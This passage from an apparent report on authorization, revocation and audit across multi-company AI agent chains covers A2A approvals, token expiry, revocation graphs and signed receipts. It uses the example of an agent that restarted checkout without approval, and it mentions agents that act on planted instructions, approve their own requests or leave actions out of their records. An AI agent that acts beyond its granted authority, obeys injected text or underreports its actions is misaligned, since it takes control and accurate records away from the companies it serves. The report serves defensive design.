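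The team used a program called Tamarin to search models of four payment protocols for such sequences and found 40 previously undocumented inconsistencies, ten of them in AP2. Most of these are gaps in the specifications, and the count doesn't show how many production systems have the same faults. The service can prevent the double charge by storing the request's identifier and result together with the charge, so that a repeated request returns the earlier result.

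That remedy works because both requests reach the same service. Detecting a harmful combination of requests spread across several companies' services would still require the shared history that *Bounded Agents* assumes.

The owner of each resource can still limit what a permitted request returns. Salas treats sending sensitive data across a company boundary as an effect that needs its own approval, because nobody can take the data back. By the same reasoning, the vendor's log server should omit customers' addresses from its answers unless the authorization specifically includes them.

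## How do approval and revocation travel along a chain?

A2A lets an agent pause a task to ask for permission, and the request can pass from agent to agent until it reaches a person. The protocol has no way to take permission back. If the retailer's head of operations approves a change to the orders table and wants to withdraw the approval a minute later, the contractor's database may keep accepting it until it expires.

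### A request for approval

Suppose the contractor's rules require approval before its agent alters a customer's table. When the agent decides that the orders table needs an index, the exchange could go like this:

1. The contractor's agent sets its task to "auth required" and adds a status message explaining that it needs approval to add an index. If the vendor's agent is waiting for the result of its call, the call returns at this point.
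2. The vendor's agent can't give that approval, so it sets its own task for the retailer to "auth required" and writes its own status message.
3. The retailer's on-call agent started from an alert, so it has no A2A task of its own to pause. It sends the question to the head of operations' phone.
4. She approves, refuses, or replies with a correction such as "wait until 3 a.m."
5. If she approves, an authorization server sends a credential to the contractor's agent over a separate secure channel.
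6. The contractor's agent adds the index. It can start as soon as the credential arrives, without another message from the vendor's agent.

Because of step 6, the vendor's agent might not notice that work has resumed, so the A2A Protocol specification recommends that it keep following the task's updates.

The request may also stop before it reaches the retailer. Under the specification, an agent that receives such a request can fulfill it directly or contact another person, agent or service. The vendor's agent could approve the index itself or ask one of the vendor's engineers. This may be acceptable if the contract leaves database decisions to the vendor. If the retailer wants to make the final decision, the contractor's server has to require an approval it can trace to the retailer.

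### What the pause leaves undefined

| Question | Answer in A2A |
|---|---|
| How does an agent ask? | It opens a task, sets the state and explains what it needs |
| How does the request reach a person? | Each agent may pause its own task and pass the request on |
| How does the credential come back? | Outside the A2A messages, unless the parties agree otherwise |
| What does the approval look like, and which actions does it cover? | Undefined |
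| How long does it last? | Undefined |
| How can someone withdraw it? | Undefined |

AGNTCY quotes a section of the protocol's working draft that leaves the undefined points to the agent's developer, the issuer of the credential or an A2A extension. The same section forbids an agent from treating the paused state as authorization. The agent requesting permission sets that state itself, so it could otherwise approve its own request just by making it.

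Google Cloud's reference describes the state as requiring "authentication". A developer who reads only that line might treat the state as a sign-in prompt, but signing in identifies a person without showing what she has agreed to.

An approval also doesn't necessarily cover later messages in the same task, as Ghumare points out. After the head of operations approves the index, the vendor's agent could send another message asking the contractor's agent to delete old orders. The task identifier would be the same, but she never agreed to a deletion. This is a good reason for AGNTCY's proposed task-bound authorization to name the action as well as the task.

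The separate channel in step 5 keeps the credential away from the agents in between. If it came back through A2A messages, the on-call agent, the vendor's agent and anyone who had taken over either of them could read it. According to the specification, parties that have to send the credential through these messages should encrypt it and bind it to the agent that asked for it, so that no other agent can read or use it.

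The separate channel is awkward to set up between companies, because the contractor has no reason to let its server accept a credential from the retailer. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) describes an extension that could help. The agent that needs approval sends the client agent a request for verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that anyone can check without contacting the issuer. The client agent can forward the request to a wallet app on a person's phone, and the person's signed answer is valid only for that request.

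The contractor could use this to confirm that the head of operations holds that job, if someone it trusts has issued her a credential for it. The contractor would still have to decide what her approval permits and for how long. In April 2026, the extension had two open-source implementations but was not yet an official part of A2A.

### AGNTCY's approval rule

AGNTCY's policy system already lets an administrator mark certain tools "Needs Approval". When an agent calls one of these tools, the system holds the call and notifies a registered device, showing the calling agent, the service it called and the tool. The system then waits a short time for a person to answer.

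AGNTCY suggests connecting this rule to the A2A pause. A call to a marked tool would then put the agent's task into the "auth required" state rather than fail when nobody answers quickly. The request would travel up the chain, a person would decide, and the authorization would go back to the agent that asked. The tool server would check its policy again before acting.

The short timer suits an engineer with a phone in hand, while the A2A pause can last until someone who is asleep wakes up and responds. Combining the two makes sense, but nobody has connected them yet. If a chain also uses MCP's extension for long-running tasks, the same decision might appear as "input required" at one hop and "auth required" at the next.

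### The receiver has to ask

In the original incident, neither the vendor's agent nor the contractor's agent asked for approval before acting. A2A doesn't require an agent to ask before using a permission it already has.

The retailer can write "ask before you restart anything" in its message. A capable model will probably comply most of the time, but a manipulated one could ignore it. The pause is dependable only if a check outside the agent enforces it, such as AGNTCY's rule at the vendor's restart tool. Before relying on approvals, the retailer should ask the vendor which actions its agent cannot perform without approval.

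### What a distant approver can judge

AGNTCY argues that an approver needs to know the objective she originally delegated and the specific action an agent is now requesting. That is probably enough for the restart, because the head of operations knows whether a sale is running and what a minute of downtime costs.

The index is harder to judge, because she may not know whether adding it will block new orders for several minutes or whether the slow query is the cause. She depends on the database agent's diagnosis, which reaches her through two other agents that each write their own status message. A warning that orders will stop for four minutes could arrive as "database optimization needs approval".

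It would be safer to pass the contractor's request up unchanged and signed, with the action, the table, the expected interruption and a time limit. She could then judge the effect on the shop and leave the choice of index to the contractor. The original objective can only help her decide because, as AGNTCY points out, a server can't check a call against an objective written in prose.

Approvals also lose their value if there are too many, because someone whose phone asks about every log query will soon approve without reading.

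### Three ways to revoke a permission

The simplest way to limit a permission is to let it expire soon. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends short-lived credentials and describes them as an alternative to explicit revocation. The server needs only a clock to enforce the expiry, but the agent has to fetch new credentials often.

The server can instead check with the issuer at each use that the token is still valid. A revocation then takes effect at the next call, but each check adds a network request, and an outage at the issuer stops all work. AGNTCY's system gets a similar result by checking its policy at each call, so a changed rule can apply before any token expires.

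Or the issuer can send an event when someone withdraws a permission. The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework, which Kasselman and colleagues include among the standards for agents, lets one organization send security events like this to another. The organizations have to set up the connection beforehand, and if an event is lost, the old permission stays in place.

Suppose the head of operations delegates a task to the on-call agent, which hands it to the vendor's agent, which hands it to the database agent. For this third hop, the contractor's authorization server issues the database agent a token at minute 1, valid for 15 minutes. The head of operations withdraws her consent at minute 2. If the issuer learns of this immediately, how long the token remains usable depends on how the database checks it.

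| What the database does | Exposure after minute 2 |
|---|---|
| Checks only the expiry time | 14 minutes |
| Checks only the expiry time, with a token valid for 3 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Asks the issuer at each use | None for new calls |
| Asks the issuer, but stores each answer for a minute | Up to 1 minute |
| Receives an event after 10 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Relies on an event that never arrives | 14 minutes |

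The head of operations withdrew her consent at the retailer, and notice of the withdrawal has to pass through the vendor before it reaches the contractor's server, which may take some time. Until then, checking the token with the contractor's issuer at every call doesn't help, because the issuer will keep confirming that the token is valid.

Renewals can lengthen the delay. Suppose the vendor's agent also got a 15-minute token at minute 1. Just before minute 16, it could use that token to get a new one for the database agent, which would last until about minute 31. The withdrawal at minute 2 would then take almost half an hour to take effect. AgentCap's rule that a derived token can't outlive its parent would prevent this.

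If the server accepts it, a macaroon that requires confirmation from the retailer's approval service could give the retailer more direct control. If each confirmation lasts one minute, the retailer can end the permission by withholding the next one.

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) suggests planning for the operations an agent carries out after its authority is revoked but before the revocation takes effect. An agent that performs v operations a minute could carry out up to v × (TTL + δ) of them in that time, where TTL is how long the authority lasts without a new check and δ is how long the revocation takes to arrive. At ten operations a minute, a 15-minute TTL and a half-minute delay allow up to 155 operations, which is tolerable if the agent is reading logs but not if it is deleting tables.

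### Which agents should lose authority?

An agent may have authority from several sources, so withdrawing one handoff doesn't always cut off the agent. Suppose the contractor's database agent works for the vendor's operations agent and also for the retailer's reporting agent, which the head of operations authorized separately. If the vendor withdraws its handoff, the reporting work should continue.

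VERA draws every handoff as an edge in a graph G. An agent has authority if an unbroken path of valid handoffs connects it to a trusted starting point, such as the head of operations. Write reach(G) for the set of agents with such a path. When someone withdraws the edge e, the agents that should lose authority are:

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)

T(e) is the set of agents that had a path before the withdrawal and have none afterwards. In the example, T(e) is empty because the database agent still has its path through the reporting agent. Without the reporting agent, T(e) would contain the database agent.

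Two common shortcuts revoke either too much authority or too little. Cutting off the receiving agent and every agent below it would needlessly stop the reporting work. Cutting off only the agents in one company's own systems can leave others running. If the retailer withdraws the whole job and the vendor revokes authority only in its own systems, the operations agent loses its authority but the contractor's agent keeps working.

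A program must calculate the effects of simultaneous withdrawals together. If the vendor's handoff and the reporting agent's handoff end at the same time, the database agent has no path left. But a program that considers each withdrawal separately will find the other path intact and won't cut off the database agent. In 39,991 sampled sets of withdrawals from random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have been cut off in about 21% of cases. This error could easily happen after a security incident, when administrators withdraw many permissions together.

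In VERA, the company that hands over work signs the handoff, and the receiving company signs a complete list of the handoffs its agent has accepted. This list prevents anyone from hiding a surviving handoff to make an active agent look cut off. A signed roster of all agents with authority prevents anyone from leaving an agent out. A server with the companies' public keys can then check a withdrawal without asking a central authority.

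The main test ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. The verifier accepted all 500 valid proofs and rejected all 500 withdrawals signed by the wrong party and all 260 attempts to leave out a handoff. Across 1,960 withdrawals, the method that cuts off every agent further down the chain was right in 35.7% of cases, and the method limited to one company was right in 49.0%. The second method missed agents in all 880 cases where the loss of authority should have crossed a company boundary. VERA was right every time, but its own rule defined the correct answer, so the other methods' failures are more informative.

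Checking a proof took about half a second for a graph of 2,000 agents. A server checks a proof once for each batch of withdrawals, not at every tool call.

The companies would have to reveal a lot about their agents. The proof was about two thirds the size of the full signed graph, and the shared roster would expose a vendor's subcontractors. VERA also leaves the delivery of revocations to other systems, so it can determine that the database agent should lose authority at minute 2, but the database might not receive the revocation until minute 16.

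Another limitation, more important for the retailer, is that VERA treats an agent as authorized as long as any one delegation path survives. The database agent keeps its authority through the reporting work, so it could keep working on the index unless the server also knows which job each request belongs to. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule.

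### Passing on news of a compromised agent

*Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) ties each request to one path and also considers the condition of the agents along it. An attacker might take over the retailer's on-call agent after it has delegated the task. Everyone's tokens would still be valid, and nobody would have withdrawn anything, but the vendor and the contractor should probably stop making changes on that agent's behalf.

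The model separates the permissions that agent i received through the path, Dᵢ, from those it may use at time t, Eᵢ(t). Eᵢ(t) is always a subset of Dᵢ, so a security event can reduce the permissions an agent may use, and a later recovery can restore only those it originally received.

Information about a problem passes both up and down the chain. A problem with the on-call agent can restrict the agents after it. If the database agent reads a planted instruction, the vendor's work on the same job also comes under review, because the vendor's agent may be about to restart checkout based on a false report. Other jobs continue as before. The affected job can go into a restricted mode or a stricter "jail" mode, which might allow only reading approved diagnostic data.

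Suppose the contractor's policy takes the on-call agent's condition into account for changes but not for reads. The database would then decide as follows.

| Latest information | Read the orders table | Add an index |
|---|---|---|
| All agents are normal | Allowed | Allowed |
| The on-call agent may be compromised | Allowed | Refused |
| No recent report on the on-call agent | Allowed | Refused |
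| The database agent has read a planted instruction, and its job is in jail mode | Only if jail mode permits it | Refused |
| An agent outside this path is compromised | Allowed | Allowed |

These decisions follow from the rules. Khan and Syed did not build or test a system, and they assume that another program detects the compromise and reports it correctly. They also assume that the policy and enforcement components can be trusted, and they don't specify how separate systems would keep their information synchronized. In the retailer's chain, each company would have to tell the others promptly if one of its agents were taken over, which it might be reluctant to admit.

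Refusing changes when a report is missing is a sensible default, but if the retailer's monitoring fails along with its checkout, the contractor's database will reject the repair just when the retailer needs it.

### Cancelling a task and undoing its effects

The head of operations can also try to stop the work itself. A `CancelTask` request returns an error if the vendor's agent has already finished or can't stop at that stage. The contractor's agent is working on a separate task, so the vendor's agent has to send it another cancellation request.

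Cancelling a task doesn't revoke the tokens issued for it, and revoking a token doesn't interrupt a command that is already running, so the retailer may need to do both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) notes that a delegated agent may continue after its parent changes the plan, and that a queued message may go out after someone withdraws approval for it.

Work that has already taken effect stays in place after a cancellation.

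| Effect | What remains | Can someone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| The new index | The index stays on the orders table | Yes, by removing it |
| The restart of checkout | Interrupted purchases | No, although customers can try again |
| Log data sent to the contractor | Copies at the contractor | No, the retailer can only ask the contractor to delete them |
| A restart scheduled for later | The scheduled command | Yes, if someone removes it in time |

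The retailer can't reopen a canceled task, so it would need a new one to have the index removed. Removing the index also requires permission to alter the orders table. If the retailer has just revoked that permission, or the job is in jail mode, the database agent can't remove the index.

The head of operations can plan for this when she approves the index. Her approval could let the agent add one named index within the next 15 minutes and remove it within the next day. The contractor's server would need to treat these as separate permissions, so that withdrawing the first leaves the second in place.

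## Who can establish afterwards what the agents did?

Only the hosting vendor can connect the retailer's message to the restart of checkout, because only its records contain both. The retailer knows that it asked for help and that checkout went down for half a minute, while the contractor knows that the vendor asked about a slow table. To learn more, the retailer needs the other two companies' records and a reason to trust that those records are accurate.

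### Three sets of logs

Suppose the on-call agent's message opened task R-17 at the vendor, and the vendor's message to the contractor opened task V-52.

| Record | Facts it holds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer's gateway log | The log queries, the message, R-17 and the final note | Everything the vendor's agent did |
| Retailer's shop metrics | Checkout stopped at 2:14 for 30 seconds | Who ordered the restart |
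| Vendor's agent log | R-17, V-52 and the reasons the model gave | Proof that those reasons are the real ones |
| Vendor's gateway log | The `restart_service` call and the rule that allowed it | The customer's task, unless the vendor adds it |
| Vendor's restart service log | The time, the service and the agent's account | The task and the reason |
| Contractor's task records | V-52 and the vendor's message | The retailer's name, unless the vendor included it |
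| Contractor's database log | The command that added the index, and the account | The task, unless the contractor adds it |

If the vendor's gateway log omits R-17, an investigator has to match records by time. That may work on a night with little activity. But if the agent serves forty shops and restarted checkout for two reasons within a few minutes, the investigator can only guess which records belong together, and a clock that runs two minutes fast can lead to the wrong match.

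A call can have a valid credential and pass every check even when nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorized. Surapani and colleagues call this the "attribution gap". They cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and the identity company Strata, in which only 28% of organizations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

### Task identifiers and traces

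Since version 1.0, A2A has let a client list its tasks at another agent, which gives an investigator a starting point. Ghumare notes that the list includes only tasks the caller is authorized to see. The retailer could find R-17 the next morning, but not V-52, which belongs to the vendor. Even R-17 might be gone, because the protocol's development kit keeps tasks in memory by default and loses them when the agent's program restarts.

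Distributed tracing is the usual way to join records from several programs. The first program creates a trace number. Each later step gets its own number and also records the number of the step that caused it. For the slow checkout, the trace would look like this:

| Step | Caused by | Action | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Send the request for help | Retailer |
| 2 | 1 | Work on R-17 | Vendor |
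| 3 | 2 | Ask about the orders table | Vendor |
| 4 | 3 | Add the index | Contractor |
| 5 | 2 | Restart checkout | Vendor |

This works only if every company reads the incoming trace number, logs it with each tool call, passes it on and later hands over its records. The retailer's trail to the index stops at step 3 if the contractor ignores the number, and at step 1 if the vendor withholds its records. Ghumare describes tracing support in the development kit as an optional extra, and notes that developers instrument the A2A exchange and the tool calls behind it separately.

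*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that every A2A server log the identities of both agents, the task, the skill, the authorized scopes, the outcome and the step that caused the call. The retailer could reasonably ask the vendor for these records, but they would still be only the vendor's account. A trace number would not verify them, because anyone can copy one into a false record.

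### Preserving the original authorization

A trace can lead back to the on-call agent, but the head of operations may also want to prove what she authorized. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a token for this, called Human Delegation Provenance. The retailer's system would record her identity, a sentence such as "diagnose slow checkout", the permitted tools, a maximum number of handoffs, a session identifier and an expiry time. It would sign all of this to produce the root signature σ₀.

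Each handoff then adds an entry h, a "hop", with an agent's name, the time and a short summary of what the agent is about to do. The signature on hop n covers the root signature and all the earlier hops with their signatures:

σₙ = Sign(σ₀, (h₁, σ₁), …, (hₙ₋₁, σₙ₋₁), hₙ)

Changing the authorization or an early hop therefore breaks the signatures that follow. A verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time, so it can check the token without contacting anyone. According to Dalugoda, checking a ten-hop chain takes under two milliseconds. But if someone cuts off the last hop, the shorter chain still verifies.

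HDP records limits but does not enforce them. In version 0.1, the issuer's key also signs every hop. A hop that names the vendor's agent would show that the retailer's system recorded it, but the vendor could deny that its agent was involved. HDP does prove who signed each hop, as Surapani and colleagues say, but that proof is less useful when the signer is always the same. Dalugoda plans separate keys for agents in version 0.2.

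Dalugoda also treats an action without a matching token as a sign of an unauthorized instruction. But someone has to know about the action first, and HDP can't report an action that the agent leaves out.

### Receipts for each action

Pidlisnyi (2026), in *Agent Passport System (APS)*, an individual IETF draft, records a single action in three signed parts. If the vendor used it, the restart would produce these:

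| Record | Signed by | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The operations agent | It wants to restart checkout, under a named delegation |
| Decision | The vendor's gateway | Permit, deny or narrow, with an expiry time for a permit |
| Result | The vendor's gateway | Succeeded, failed or unknown |

The decision contains a hash of the intent, and the result contains a hash of the decision, so nobody can attach a permit for one restart to the result of another. Each permit works only once. Before forwarding the call, the gateway has to mark the permit as used and check again that nobody has revoked the authority behind it. If the connection drops after the command goes out, the gateway reports "unknown" because it can't determine whether checkout restarted.

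All three signatures come from the vendor's side. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, objects to this kind of arrangement because the company that runs an agent can rewrite the agent's history before the owner sees it. AgentROA's gateway receipts have the same weakness. Figuera's own protocol, Sello, has the called service write the receipt:

1. The service checks the agent's token, which also contains the owner's public encryption key.
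2. It carries out or refuses the request.
3. It writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the request and response.
4. It encrypts the receipt for the owner, signs it and publishes it in a public log that accepts additions but no changes.
5. The owner later searches the log for a hash of the token and decrypts what it finds.

Producing a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds on a laptop, not counting the time to send it to the log. Sello would suit a retailer whose agent calls many unrelated services, because the agent can't forge those services' signatures.

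Sello would help much less with the restart. The restart service belongs to the vendor, so the vendor would be vouching for its own action. The operations agent also presents the vendor's token, which contains the vendor's encryption key, so the service would address the receipt to the vendor, and the retailer could neither find nor read it. If the service required a token from the retailer, the retailer could find and read the receipt, but the vendor would still be vouching for itself. Adoption is another obstacle. In May 2026, Figuera put the number of services using Sello at zero.

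*Agent Authenticator* (2026) assigns signing to a separate program that holds the agent's keys and must approve every call that needs a credential. Each call carries a hash of the records so far, so the services the agent calls hold evidence that would reveal later changes to those records. An administrator can switch the program off, but the missing "heartbeat" signals reveal the interruption. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, are recorded only if the agent's own software reports them.

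### What a valid receipt proves

Suppose the vendor gives the retailer a valid receipt from its restart service. The receipt proves that someone with the service's key signed the statement "the operations agent restarted checkout at 2:14", and that nobody has changed the statement since. A public log can also prove that the receipt existed by a certain time.

The statement may still be false, because a signature doesn't show that what was signed is true. Surapani and colleagues also distinguish proof that someone used a key from proof that a person intended the result. The head of operations may have signed "fix slow checkout" without expecting a restart, and more cryptography can't establish what she meant.

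Receipts also cannot show that nothing else happened. Checking the signature on every receipt does not reveal a restart that has no receipt. The vendor could provide a valid receipt for the restart at 2:14 and none for a second restart at 3:40. Pidlisnyi's draft therefore forbids a verifier from treating a missing record as evidence that nobody used another route.

A public log doesn't close this gap. As Figuera explains, the log's operator could return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass verification.

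The retailer needs a separate record, J, of what happened to the resource. Any restart in J but not in R went unreported. Salas used this comparison to find the eight extra effects in the experiment with direct credentials. For checkout, the retailer already has a rough version of J in its own metrics, which would show two interruptions, but it has nothing similar for the orders table. It can rule out a second change to that table only if the contractor shares the database's own log or an independent gateway records every command, and only if the resulting record is complete.

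### Eon's provenance extension

A retailer may want to check an agent's conclusions as well as its actions. The vendor's note said checkout was running normally again but gave no evidence. Eon describes having the same problem with ordinary business questions in its account for the Agentic AI Foundation. Its example is an answer that tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week. A colleague who reads that number can't tell which tasks it counts or how old the data is. Eon's engineers call this missing provenance the biggest gap they hit.

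One A2A extension sends a "DataContext" envelope in the message's metadata. The envelope contains the query the agent ran, the definitions it used, the data's source and freshness, a confidence level, and flags for governance rules. A second person can then repeat the query or dispute a definition without asking the first person how the answer was produced.

The hosting vendor could attach the same kind of evidence to its note, such as the checkout response times before and after the restart. This would expose an honest mistake quickly. It would offer less protection against a dishonest agent, because the same agent supplies both the answer and the evidence.

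### Duties passed down a supply chain

The retailer can make the vendor answer for actions that the retailer can't check or block. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a well-developed model for this. Suppose the retailer has customers in the EU and the orders table holds their names and addresses. The retailer is then the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is a "processor", which handles the data on the retailer's behalf, and the contractor is another processor that the vendor has engaged.

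Article 28 then works as follows:

- The vendor needs the retailer's written authorization before it engages the contractor. If the authorization is general, the vendor has to announce any new or replacement processor so that the retailer can object.
- The vendor may process the data only on the retailer's documented instructions. It must provide the information needed to show compliance and allow audits, including inspections.
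- Under Article 28(4), the vendor must impose the same data protection obligations on the contractor by contract or another binding legal act.
- If the contractor fails to meet those obligations, the vendor remains fully liable to the retailer for the contractor's performance.

The last rule is especially useful to a company that has never met the contractor. The retailer can hold the vendor responsible without first proving which of the two agents made the mistake. The rule also gives the vendor a good reason to choose its contractors carefully and keep their records.

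The GDPR covers personal data, so it would not by itself give the retailer a claim for sales lost during a restart. But the retailer can copy the GDPR's structure into its hosting contract. The contract could list the actions that need approval, name the permitted subcontractors and require the vendor to pass on the same terms to them. It should also require all parties to log task identifiers with each tool call and produce the logs promptly after an incident. They should have to keep the logs for an agreed period, because an audit right is of little use if the vendor has already deleted the relevant log.

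How much the vendor must pay matters as much as whether it is liable. Suppose an outage costs the retailer $200,000 and the contract caps compensation at one month's fee of $10,000. The vendor then pays only a twentieth of the loss, even though it is fully liable for its contractor.

### Responsibility in a delegation chain

Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) that delegation has to transfer responsibility and accountability along with the task. They warn of an "accountability vacuum" in long delegation chains, where the person who wanted the task done is so far removed from the agent that did it that nobody is clearly accountable for the result.

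Their remedy is a "liability firebreak", a point in the chain where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down or stop and ask the person who started the work for fresh authority. The vendor's agent would have to either accept liability for the contractor's work or wake the retailer's head of operations. The first option closely resembles Article 28(4). The agent has no money or legal standing, so the company that runs it would have to accept the liability in advance.

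The three researchers also warn against adding a person to the chain merely to absorb blame. The head of operations would be such a person if she had to approve an index at two in the morning with no way to judge it. If the contract ended the vendor's responsibility once she approved, the vendor could blame her for faults she could not have caught.

### What public bodies ask for

Official guidance asks for identifiable agents and reliable records, but it mostly leaves the method open. *AI Identity* and Surapani and colleagues summarize the main documents:

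| Body or law | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| US National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), February 2026 | Work on agent authentication, authorization, non-repudiation, prompt injection controls and governance |
| Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, October 2025 | A registry of trusted agents, short-lived tokens, and no passing of privileges between agents without explicit authorization |
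| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Automatic event logs, human oversight and retention of the logs |

The NCCoE, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, wants logs that agent systems can't tamper with. According to *AI Identity*, it also sees the lack of a standard format for delegation chains as an obstacle to companies adopting agents. Its concept paper contains no implementation guidance, so companies can't yet build to it. A related US program, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, began in February 2026 to turn these aims into standards that different products can share.

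Singapore's rule is the most concrete of the three on handoffs. If the on-call agent's privileges went to the vendor's agent, someone would have to explicitly authorize the transfer. The rule might not apply to the original restart, which used privileges the vendor's agent already had.

The EU AI Act's logging duty applies only to high-risk systems. Surapani and colleagues stress that a system's field of use doesn't automatically make it high-risk, and an agent that manages an online shop probably isn't. The Act also requires results such as traceability but lets companies choose the architecture. *AI Identity* found in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents, so ordinary contracts mostly determine who is liable.

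### Known firms and agents met at run time

Companies that already know each other can make a good case for relying on contracts and audits. The retailer outsourced its servers long before it had an on-call agent, and it never inspected each command the vendor's engineers typed. The vendor has to pay for carelessness under the contract, and it also wants to keep the retailer as a customer. It is also the company best placed to install a gateway, limit its agent's credentials and supervise the contractor.

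A contract can include conditions that a token can't, such as "fix it if that is safe". No server can evaluate that condition, but an expert or a court can decide afterwards whether a competent hosting company would have restarted checkout during a sale. If a restart loses a few minutes of sales, a contract may well be enough, provided that the vendor keeps usable records and can afford the compensation.

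The objection is that a contract provides a remedy only after the harm. Money can't restore deleted orders if there is no backup, or remove customers' addresses from a stranger's computer. An agent can also repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anybody reads the first log. Each incident may be too small to justify a claim, although together they cost a lot. The retailer's case also rests largely on records that the vendor keeps, which is a problem when the vendor is the defendant.

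Surapani and colleagues find that tools for tracing and auditing work well within one organization but fail between organizations, because no shared custodian holds the evidence. Two companies with a contract can appoint one, such as an independent log service. The vendor could send the service a copy of each restart record as each restart happens, which costs little and stops either side from rewriting the record after a dispute begins.

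The case is much harder when the vendor's agent finds another agent at runtime. There is no contract or agreed log format, and there may be no company with assets to sue. If personal data is involved, Article 28 of the GDPR is also an obstacle, because the retailer must have authorized the new processor or had a chance to object.

Better identification could help the retailer find whoever is behind such an agent. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes a national identity layer for China that ties an agent's signing key to a person, so that a company holding a signed request can trace it to the person responsible. The identity layer doesn't cover harm that leaves no signed record, so the victim would need conventional evidence in those cases. Even if the victim identifies the person responsible, that person may not be able to pay.

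The retailer should therefore let its vendor hand work to unfamiliar agents only when it could easily recover from the worst result. Only companies that have accepted responsibility in writing should be able to change the orders table, and only within limits enforced by the database, because neither a signed receipt nor a successful lawsuit would restore the missing orders.
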